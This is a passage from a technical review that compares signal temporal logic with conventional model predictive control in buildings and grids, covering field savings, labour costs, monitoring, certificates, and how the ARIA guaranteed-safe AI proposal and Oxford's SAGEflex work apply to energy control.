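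| Taousser and colleagues, voltage (two studies) | Simulation | MPC with a different objective and less storage input | No |
| Takayama and colleagues, railway station | Simulation | None given | No |
| Ferrari Maglia and colleagues, microgrid | Hardware-in-the-loop | Simulation of the same system | No |
| Takayama, French grid | Described as an industrial deployment, without live measurements | None given | No |

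Zhang and colleagues come closest to isolating the effect of the logic, because their two controllers share a model and an objective. But the timed rule is an extra requirement, so their comparison measures how much meeting it worsens the objective. No test in the table includes a controller with the same formula written by hand as ordinary constraints, so the published results give no evidence that the logic itself improves control.

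### Conventional control in real buildings

Conventional MPC has a much longer record outside simulation. Besides the Oak Ridge gymnasium and the physical microgrids described earlier, it has run in many homes, offices and campuses. *Prime Time for Model-Predictive Control?* (Pritoni, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes four field projects in California between 2022 and 2025. Each controller shifted electricity use away from six-hour high-price periods.

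| Site | Main equipment | Load reduction at high prices | Energy cost saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| One house | Car charger, air conditioner, dryer, dishwasher | 50–80% | 50–70% |
| Six small commercial buildings | Heat pumps | About 30% | About 10% |
| One large office | Air handlers, heat pump | 40–65% | 50–60% |
| One university campus | Chillers, two-million-gallon cold-water tank | About 80% | About 10% |

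These results are preliminary, and the percentages cover only the equipment that MPC controlled. The prices were test signals based on California grid data, so the savings were not reductions in actual bills. The campus shifted about 80% of its load but cut costs by only about 10%, which shows that shifting load is not the same as saving money. In the office, the large energy savings came from reducing simultaneous heating and cooling, a fault that simpler control changes might also have reduced.

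*Lessons learned from field demonstrations of model predictive control and reinforcement learning* (Khabbazi, Pergantis and colleagues, 2025) gives a more cautious estimate. It reviews 104 papers with 206 field tests, 183 of which used MPC. The estimate excludes tests that had a simulated baseline, covered only a small part of a building, or lasted less than a week. In the 29% of papers that remained, the average cost saving, weighted by test length, was 16% in homes and 13% in commercial buildings.

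The excluded tests tended to report larger savings. In commercial buildings, controllers that ran only some of the rooms saved 27% of energy on average, compared with 13% for controllers that ran whole buildings. Khabbazi and colleagues suspect that neighboring rooms supplied some uncounted heat. *Small HVAC Control Demonstrations in Larger Buildings Often Overestimate Savings* (2026) is about this problem. Short tests have a similar bias, because a controller can start with warm walls, draw heat from them for a few days and leave them cold. In homes, the average cost saving was 57% in tests shorter than a week and 22% in longer ones.

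Prices may partly explain the higher Californian figures. Pritoni and colleagues cite an analysis in which savings were larger when prices varied more. Khabbazi and colleagues expected a similar effect but had too few reliable tests to check it.

Field tests are still rare. Pritoni and colleagues found them in about 4% of more than 2,100 papers on MPC in buildings, and Khabbazi and colleagues found the same share among 2,892 papers on MPC and reinforcement learning. It is therefore normal for a method to be tested mainly in simulation, but conventional MPC has enough field tests to estimate typical savings, while STL control does not.

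According to Khabbazi and colleagues, many field controllers solve linear or quadratic programs with strict equipment limits and soft temperature limits. Such a controller can let a room get too warm for a while, but its penalty weights determine for how long. A timed rule sets the duration directly, so the requirement itself is different, whichever notation the engineer uses.

### Where the work goes

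Pritoni and colleagues point to the labor of setting up conventional MPC as the reason for its slow adoption, despite reported cost savings of 13–16%. Their time estimates for each phase appear below, next to what STL could plausibly change.

| Phase | Time | What STL could change |
|---|---|---|
| Finding and auditing a site | Days | Nothing |
| Repairing or upgrading existing controls, if needed | Weeks for each | Nothing |
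| Connecting the data | Days to weeks | A monitor could detect lost commands |
| Designing and developing MPC | Weeks to months | Writing the constraints |
| Installing and tuning it | Weeks | Time limits could replace some penalty weights |
| Handing it over to staff | Days to weeks | Staff could read the requirements, with training |

The times include some research work that a commercial installer could skip. Most of the design work goes into the model, which must predict temperatures accurately but be simple enough to solve every few minutes. Even identical equipment may need a different model if the sensors differ.

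Two labor estimates suggest that STL could save only a small share of the work in a control project. Khabbazi and colleagues cite a commercial project that took 239 person-days, including 79 for developing and integrating the model and 30 for the controller software. Even if STL had eliminated all the software work, the project would have taken only 13% less labor. Mulayim and colleagues estimate that MPC for another house like the one in Indiana would take nine engineer-days: four for sensors and data connections, one for choosing a model structure, and four for preparing data, fitting the model and tuning the weights. Writing constraints takes too little time to be listed as a separate task.

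Saving even one of those days would be valuable, because Mulayim and colleagues put the cost of an engineer-day at more than $1,000, while Pergantis and colleagues estimated that MPC could save the Indiana house about $300 a year in heating costs. Those savings would take at least 30 years to cover nine days of work. *Why Has Advanced Commercial HVAC Control Not Yet Achieved Its Promise?* (2024) urges researchers to concentrate on the business case, and such a long payback period supports that advice.

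Signal temporal logic is most likely to save effort in tuning. Every 12 hours, the controller in the Indiana house set its discomfort penalty to the lowest value that kept predicted dissatisfaction below 10%. The researchers then multiplied this value by factors they had found by experiment, 1.1 during the day and 0.2 at night. An explicit limit on how far and how long the temperature may drift could make some of this tuning unnecessary, but the Kelvin-hour budget of Shi and Jones serves the same purpose without temporal logic.

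A related obstacle is dependence on experts, which Pritoni and colleagues call the "PhD-in-the-loop" problem because highly trained researchers often have to keep watching and adjusting the controller. STL would not remove the need to update models when equipment changes or fails, and it would also require some knowledge of logic. Pritoni and colleagues also report that nobody has clearly defined who is accountable when an automated controller fails. Here, a precise statement of what the controller had to do would help settle disputes, even if the installer only attached it to the contract and never gave it to an optimizer.

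Data links cause a different kind of trouble. A lost internet connection, a server restart or a change to a manufacturer's interface can leave the controller without measurements. In the Indiana house, such failures interrupted the reinforcement-learning controller five times and cost about seven days of operation. A command can also get lost on its way to the thermostat. Mulayim and colleagues recommend reading the set-point back to confirm each change, a check that fits easily into STL:

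□ (set-point sent ⇒ ◇[0, 5 min] set-point confirmed)

A programmer can do the same with a five-minute timer. Either version can raise an alarm, but the controller still needs a fallback for when the data stop.

*Practical challenges of model predictive control (MPC)*, from Berkeley Lab, adds site selection and the availability of retrofits to the obstacles in smaller buildings. Pritoni and colleagues recommend ready-made templates for common equipment, standard labels for sensors and controls, and generative AI to assemble control problems from tested parts. These remedies address the slowest phases more directly than a specification language does. If AI also writes the constraints, automatic translation will save less labor, but people will have more need for a short statement of the requirements to check those constraints against.

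### Automatic translation

Software can translate a long formula into hundreds of constraints without the mistakes a person might make, though engineers can also do this by hand. Raman and colleagues contrast automatic translation with the method used for an aircraft's electrical loads, where the controller's designers had manually turned timed requirements into mixed-integer constraints and solved them with MPC.

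The realistic alternative to signal temporal logic is a modelling language such as AMPL or JuMP, which lets an engineer write a constraint once and apply it at every time step instead of writing each row separately. Both languages also accept some "if … then" conditions directly. An engineer could write a function for "return below this limit within this many minutes", test it once and use it for every room.

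Such functions amount to a small specification language. STL's operators combine freely and always keep the same meaning, whereas a library covers only the patterns that someone has added. For buildings, a short library of scheduled limits, maximum excursions, minimum running times and degree-hour budgets covers most of the requirements in the preceding sections. Standard STL cannot express the degree-hour budget without an extra variable in the model. Automatic translation is more useful for unusual combinations, such as a deadline that starts when another condition becomes true.

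STL may also help when requirements change, though many changes affect the model instead. During a wildfire in 2024, staff at the Californian office closed the outdoor-air dampers to keep smoke out. The researchers quickly added a "smoke mode" that stopped the controller from relying on outdoor air for cooling. The model would have needed this correction with or without STL, and an STL formula would not have needed editing because the comfort requirement could stay the same.

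### One formula for control, testing and monitoring

The same STL formula can serve as a constraint in the optimizer, a pass/fail test in simulation and a monitor in the finished building. This prevents the mismatches that can arise when each is coded separately. For example, one programmer might start a 30-minute limit at the last cool reading, while another starts it at the first warm one. With readings every 15 minutes, their deadlines would differ by 15 minutes.

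A monitor can also use a thermal model to give early warning. *Model Predictive Monitoring of Dynamical Systems for Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2022) simulates a heated room in which full heating changes the temperature according to

T(k+1) = 0.86·T(k) + 4.4, with one-minute steps.

From 15 °C, the room can reach at most 17.3 °C after one minute, 19.3 °C after two and 21.0 °C after three. If the formula requires 20 °C within two minutes, the monitor can immediately report that a violation is unavoidable. In the simulated example, it identified two such traces at minutes 4 and 10, before a monitor without a model could give a verdict.

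Hand-written constraints can also check recorded data. An engineer can insert the measured temperatures and use the solver to check whether any values of the binary variables satisfy the constraints. This gives the correct verdict, but it is a roundabout way to check a log and gives no margin unless the engineer adds slack variables. A few lines of ordinary code are simpler for a single timer. STL tools save more work when there are many formulas, since they generate the monitors and calculate the margins automatically.

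However, a mistake in a shared formula affects both the controller and the test. For example, a monitor using the faulty 30-minute rule would report no violation even though the optimizer's plan left the room hot most of the time. An independent measure, such as total degree-hours, is worth adding because it might expose such a mistake.

Because a monitor can run beside a conventional controller and cannot delay its decisions, monitoring is the easiest use of STL to adopt.

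### Finding conflicting requirements

When no plan satisfies all the constraints, a solver may report only that the problem is infeasible. In *Diagnosis and Repair for Synthesis from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, Ghosh, Sadigh and colleagues trace the failure to the formula. A standard solver feature finds a small group of conflicting constraints that become compatible if any one is dropped. Their software then identifies the predicates behind these constraints, gives each a slack variable and minimizes the total slack. It repeats these steps until a plan exists, then proposes a new limit or time interval.

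Both repairs apply to the cold house from the previous section, which could reach only 19.6 °C by its one-hour deadline. Full heating could bring it to 20.9 °C after two hours, so the smallest slack is 0.4 °C at the first hour and zero afterwards. The software could propose lowering the limit to 19.6 °C or starting the requirement at two hours.

It could also propose raising the heating limit from 20 to 22.9 kW, which is useless if the installed heater cannot supply it. Similarly, when a car could not change lanes safely in a driving simulation by Ghosh and colleagues, the software raised the permitted acceleration from 1 to 3.5 and the speed limit from 1 to 1.54. The designer must therefore specify which limits are negotiable. Diagnosing a conflict that involved 39 constraints took two seconds.

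Conventional tools already provide much of this. The solver feature works for any MILP, and a soft constraint with a separate slack for each hour would also give 0.4 °C and then zero. If the engineer has named the constraints, the solver's list of conflicts may already be readable. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that soft constraints are a common way to handle infeasible problems, and present their method mainly as a tool for debugging requirements during design.

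Automatically tracing a failed row to its requirement is still useful, particularly when a nested formula has produced hundreds of rows. Ghosh and colleagues tested this on driving and aircraft power systems, so its value for buildings is unproven. It would probably help most where different people supply the requirements. For the electrolyser in the earlier microgrid, the software could identify the conflict between the one-hour minimum run and the requirement to stop when the tank is full, and suggest a shorter run.

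## How these controllers fit the guaranteed-safe AI proposal

Each of these controllers is guaranteed to meet its requirement if the model and the forecasts are right. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues call for guarantees of this form for AI systems in general, with each guarantee built from a world model, a safety specification and a verifier.

Most safety work on AI relies on testing. Evaluators put a finite list of questions to a model, or skilled users try to provoke unsafe answers. In the first thesis (the founding plan) of ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme, Dalrymple objects that such tests give little assurance about situations nobody tried. He wants a bound on the probability of harm that holds across an infinite family of starting conditions. For a heating controller, a test might simulate a house on 200 cold evenings, while a guarantee would be a proof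 that the house stays warm from every starting temperature above 20 °C whenever the outdoor temperature is above a stated limit.

### ARIA's plans for the grid

Dalrymple's thesis centres on a "gatekeeper", an AI that lets another AI act only within agreed limits. AI has three jobs in building one: helping experts write the world model and the specification, searching for proofs, and training a neural network that is easy to verify. Electricity balancing was one of four possible early demonstrations, along with supply chains, clinical trials and mobile-phone networks. Dalrymple listed four energy tasks: real-time dispatch, demand forecasting, planning new transmission capacity, and keeping network models up to date as households add solar panels.

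The target was a learned controller for a complex system that had verified probability bounds and, in simulation, outperformed uncertified controllers both in normal operation and after adverse events. A further goal was for an organization to keep a safeguarded system running in production.

In the revised thesis of May 2026, Ammann cancels the machine-learning part and moves its £18 million to tools for modelling and proof, because AI had advanced faster than expected and international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. This leaves no separate budget for a certified learned controller that outperforms its rivals. The possible uses still include dispatch, forecasting and transmission planning, and now power-electronics firmware, but cybersecurity has priority. The programme ends in late 2027, and Ammann leaves open whether there will be another call for applications that year.

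Ammann describes specifications "as probabilistic temporal-logic claims and counterfactual queries". A chance constraint on an STL formula, such as a 90% probability that a room stays above 20 °C, is a probabilistic temporal-logic claim. A counterfactual query asks what would have happened if the system had done nothing. For example, if a controller misses a heating deadline because the heater is too small, an ordinary thermostat would have missed it too, so the controller did no harm. STL cannot express this comparison between two trajectories because a formula describes only one.

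### An STL controller, part by part

| Part of the framework | In an STL controller | What people still have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| World model | Thermal or grid equations, with a range or distribution for forecast errors | That the equations and the range fit the real system |
| Safety specification | The formula, with a required probability if there is one | That the formula expresses what people want |
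| AI system | The optimizer, which makes the plans | Little, if a separate program checks each plan |
| Verifier | Usually missing | The checking program |

The solver returns only plans that satisfy its constraints, but it should not also serve as the verifier, because the same program would then both produce and check the plan. Among the published controllers, the storage controller of Xu, Julius and Chow comes closest to having a verifier, because their tube argument proves a property of a whole set of trajectories.

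### What a solver's answer proves

Dalrymple uses "certificate" to mean information that accompanies an answer and lets a program confirm it. The program must be simple enough for people to understand and verify by hand. A MILP solver is far too complicated for that, and it works with rounded numbers.

The solver's rounding can loosen the temperature limit in the 30-minute comfort rule. The constraint T ≤ 24 + M·(1 − z) enforces the 24 °C limit when z = 1, but a solver with a tolerance of 0.00001 accepts z = 0.99999 as 1. This raises the limit by a harmless 0.00002 °C if M = 2, but by a full degree if M is carelessly set to 100,000. A room at 25 °C would then satisfy the constraint.

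For a single plan, the remedy is easy. A short program runs the plan through the thermal model and evaluates the formula on the resulting temperatures. If the plan passes, it no longer matters whether the solver, the value of M or the translation software was right. Take the three-hour heating plan from the first section, which began with 1.4 kW. The exact optimum is 1.43 kW, and with the rounded value the first hour ends at

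0.8 × 18 + 0.2 × (12 + 0.7 × 1.4) = 16.996 °C

The limit was 17 °C, so a strict checker rejects the plan. An STL monitor can do this check without new code, a small advantage over handwritten constraints.

When a solver reports that no plan exists, there is no plan to check, so other evidence is needed. In a linear problem, this evidence is a list of multipliers that combine the constraints into a contradiction. The house that had to warm from 18 to 20 °C in an hour needs only one multiplier, 0.14. Its temperature after the hour is 16.8 + 0.14·Q, and multiplying the heater limit Q ≤ 20 by 0.14 shows that the temperature cannot exceed 19.6 °C. A MILP needs such a list for every family of on/off patterns that the solver ruled out. Dalrymple includes these "branch-and-bound certificates" among the kinds of certificate that the programme's proof language should support, citing work by Cheung,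 Gleixner and Steffy on verifying integer programming results. They would be useful wherever "no plan exists" triggers an emergency action such as cutting load.

### From one plan to every evening

Checking a plan verifies it for only one starting temperature and one forecast. The ARIA programme aims to establish broader claims of the form "if condition A holds now, the probability that condition B holds later lies within a stated range."

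The Indiana house already supplied a claim of this kind: from any temperature of at least 20 °C, its 20 kW heater can keep it there as long as θ never falls below 6 °C. The proof takes one line, since with full heating the next temperature is at least

0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × (6 + 0.7 × 20) = 20 °C

The same argument applies to each later hour, and it covers infinitely many starting temperatures and weather patterns. Control theorists call T − 20 a barrier certificate, meaning a quantity that some permitted action can always keep from becoming negative. If θ has a 99% chance of staying above 6 °C all night, the house can stay warm all night with at least 99% probability.

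The proof shows that enough heating is available, but not that the controller will use it. An engineer can add a small supervisor program to ensure that it does. Before each step, the supervisor computes the next indoor temperature for the lowest plausible θ and raises the heating if the result is below 20 °C. If it always assumes 6 °C when θ is really 12 °C, it holds the house at 21.2 °C, which takes 15% more heat than holding it at 20 °C. A lower bound on θ that follows the hourly forecast would use less heat.

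The supervisor works with any planner, whether it uses STL, hand-written constraints or a neural network. Ammann describes a similar design, in which the certificate covers a main controller, a runtime monitor and a backup controller together. For a fixed limit like this one, writing the planner's constraints in STL does not strengthen the guarantee.

Ammann doubts that a closed-form proof is tractable for a neural network that keeps a power grid stable, and proposes training a second network to serve as the certificate of stability. Finding such a certificate may take a lot of computing, but a small trusted program can check it.

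### The model stays outside the proof

All these proofs apply to a model's equations, which only approximate the real system. The model of the Indiana house has a typical one-hour error of 0.41 °C, so the house could have a valid certificate for 20 °C and still measure 19.6 °C. The engineer can add a margin for model error, but has to estimate its size from data rather than prove it. The wind-turbine schedule of Zhang and colleagues failed only in the detailed model, so it would have passed any check against the simple one.

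Dalrymple says teams of people must audit the models, and a monitor should compare incoming data with the model's predictions. In the Indiana house, the monitor could raise an alarm when a prediction is wrong by more than 1.23 °C, three times the typical error. If the errors follow a normal distribution, false alarms would occur about once every 15 days. An open window on a cold night might trigger a real alarm, but only after the house has cooled, so the backup controller would start with a colder house than the certificate assumes.

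A proof doesn't show that the formula is right either, so a controller could be correctly certified as meeting the faulty 30-minute rule. Ammann expects this problem to become more prominent as AI takes over the search for proofs, because trust will then depend on the specifications and assumptions.

### SAGEflex

The Oxford project SAGEflex applies ARIA's ideas to electric vehicles, heat pumps and batteries. According to the research group's project page, PSAL Oxford's *ARIA SAGEflex*, central control of millions of devices is infeasible. Multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which each device has its own learned controller, could scale to that many, but its lack of safety guarantees keeps grid operators from adopting it. The project set out to build a graded series of test problems and a software platform, and then to extend the platform to the gatekeeper method.

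One of its two listed results is a training method, *GradMAP* (Zhou, Zeng and Morstyn, 2026). In a simulation on a standard model of a distribution network, *GradMAP* trained 1,000 neural networks for 334 batteries, 333 heat pumps and 333 generators. Each neural network has 16 hidden neurons and takes eight local quantities as inputs, such as the price, the voltage and the time of day. The neural networks all share a model of the power flows during training but do not communicate in operation.

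The method penalizes voltage violations, and after each round of training it raises the penalty in proportion to the remaining violation. On one test day, the voltage peaked at 8.6% above normal after training without the penalty and at 6.0% after training with it. The limit is 5%, so the penalty removed about three-quarters of the worst violation but did not keep the voltage within the limit. It also raised the day's operating cost by 6%, from $4,452 to $4,724.

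Zhou and colleagues compared the method with two related gradient-based methods, two standard reinforcement-learning methods (one of them only in smaller tests) and a naive rule. Over 31 test days, the method had the lowest cost, and its violations were among the smallest. It cost about 12% less than the naive rule, which is easy to beat because it leaves batteries idle, holds indoor temperatures constant and runs generators at full power whatever the price.

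A central optimizer would have been a more demanding baseline. It would have to choose 96,000 power settings a day (1,000 devices at 96 time steps), which is routine for a linear approximation of the problem. With perfect forecasts, it would also show how much money the lack of communication costs. The simulation doesn't test comfort, because the house model assumes a feedback controller always keeps the temperature within its band.

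The study used neither temporal logic nor certificates. Temporal logic would add little, since the requirement "always between 0.95 and 1.05 times the normal voltage" is a list of ordinary limits. A certificate would be more valuable, but these networks cannot be certified to stay within this limit under conditions that include the test day, because the simulation of that day showed a violation. A supervisor might help here too. Each device already measures its local voltage, so a simple rule could reduce its exports as the voltage approaches the limit, whatever the neural network recommends.

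The project's other result uses reinforcement learning to adjust power caps on graphics processors (GPUs) in AI data centres to help stabilize the grid's frequency. Zhou's slides, *Multiscale Power-Grid Intelligence for AI Data Centres*, show related tests that updated the caps every half second. The measured power of a single GPU kept up with a rapidly changing target, and the combined power of 50 GPUs followed its target closely. The slides do not compare these results with another controller's, and they do not mention temporal logic or certificates.

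*GridFlexDC*, an Oxford University Innovation page offering similar power-capping technology for licensing, makes the larger claim that a one-gigawatt data centre could provide 500 MW of frequency response with a computing delay of only 0.08%. The delay can be this small because the grid rarely uses the service. In Great Britain, it activated less than 1% of the service's capacity in 2024. The page gives no test method or baseline, so the figures are better read as a sales estimate than as a field result.

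### Timed rules for learned controllers

An optimizer's constraints are already a specification that people can read and a checker can test every plan against. The penalties used to train a network influence its behaviour, but nobody can read a voltage limit from its weights, so certifying a learned controller requires a separate specification.

For fixed limits, that statement can be a list of inequalities. Temporal logic becomes useful when the requirement involves deadlines and the controller reacts to events instead of producing a plan that someone can inspect. Frequency response is a good example. Oxford University Innovation describes the service as a power adjustment within less than a second and within a tight tolerance. If P is the measured power, P* the requested power and d the permitted error, and if the adjustment must last at least ten seconds (an invented figure), the rule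 is

□ (new request ⇒ ◇[0, 1 s] □[0, 10 s] (|P − P*| ≤ d))

A grid operator could run this formula on meter data from any data centre, without access to its neural network. An ordinary test script would also work, as it would for other single timers. With half-second updates, a controller that misses one update has already used half its time, which leaves little room for error.

For timed rules, learned controllers also need an input that tracks time, because the present temperature does not show how much of the 30 minutes is left. Zhou and colleagues had a similar problem with their requirement that batteries hold enough energy at the end of the day. They gave each network an extra input that measures urgency, essentially the missing energy divided by the time left. For a 10 kWh battery that stays 2 kWh short, this input rises from 0.8 at noon to 1.6 at 6 p.m. Zhou and colleagues designed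 the input by hand for one requirement, but software could derive such inputs from an STL formula, which would save work if a controller had many timed rules.

In their overload study, Cheng and colleagues used temporal logic to measure a learned grid controller's shortfall. Fixing that shortfall would require a better controller or a supervisor.

### Are buildings and grids a good test?

According to Dalrymple, a suitable test domain should include problems ranging in size from trivial to beyond present methods. Scientists should understand the domain and be able to predict its behaviour. Its users should need AI they can trust more than current systems. It should also have existing controllers for comparison and offer benefits worth hundreds of millions of pounds a year.

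Energy systems meet most of these conditions. Test problems can grow from one room to a thousand devices on a feeder and then to a national grid. Harm is measurable in degrees, hertz and volts. Thermostats, governors and conventional MPC provide baselines, some with long records in the field. Good simulators are also available. *MARL2Grid-TR*, a benchmark developed with transmission operators, lets researchers test groups of learned controllers on the French operator RTE's detailed simulator. Researchers can also test controllers in real buildings at little risk, because a mistake in heating a room usually causes discomfort rather than an accident.

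The same qualities also make these controllers an easier test than the systems guaranteed-safe AI is meant for, which may be more capable than their overseers and could cause harms that are hard to list. A heating controller acts through one heater, and its main requirement fits on a line. Proving that it behaves well shows that the method works where the model is simple and the specification nearly obvious, but is weak evidence that anyone could write an adequate model or specification for a general-purpose AI agent.

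Buildings also fail the condition about trust. Conventional MPC spreads slowly because installing it takes too much labour, and a certificate would add more. The case for certificates is stronger for grid operators, who are legally responsible for a shared system and have good reason to demand proof before they hand control to a neural network. But they already have governors, relays and automatic generation control, and a certified learned controller would have to outperform these and conventional optimization, not just other learned controllers.

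Cybersecurity is in some ways a better place to start. Ammann cites formally verified software components that withstood sustained attacks by testers, including on a manned helicopter. A proof about a program applies to the code that runs, assuming the compiler and hardware are correct, so the model is closer to reality than a model of a house is. Attackers also search deliberately for anything the specification left out, whereas disturbances from the weather are not deliberate.

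The most informative energy experiment would use a problem that conventional methods struggle with, such as getting thousands of devices to meet a shared, timed voltage rule when they cannot communicate continuously. Researchers could add a certified supervisor to GradMAP's neural networks, then compare the combined system with a central optimizer and with a simple rule that reduces exports when the local voltage is high. If the simple rule keeps the voltage within its limits at a similar cost, the neural networks and temporal logic are unnecessary.
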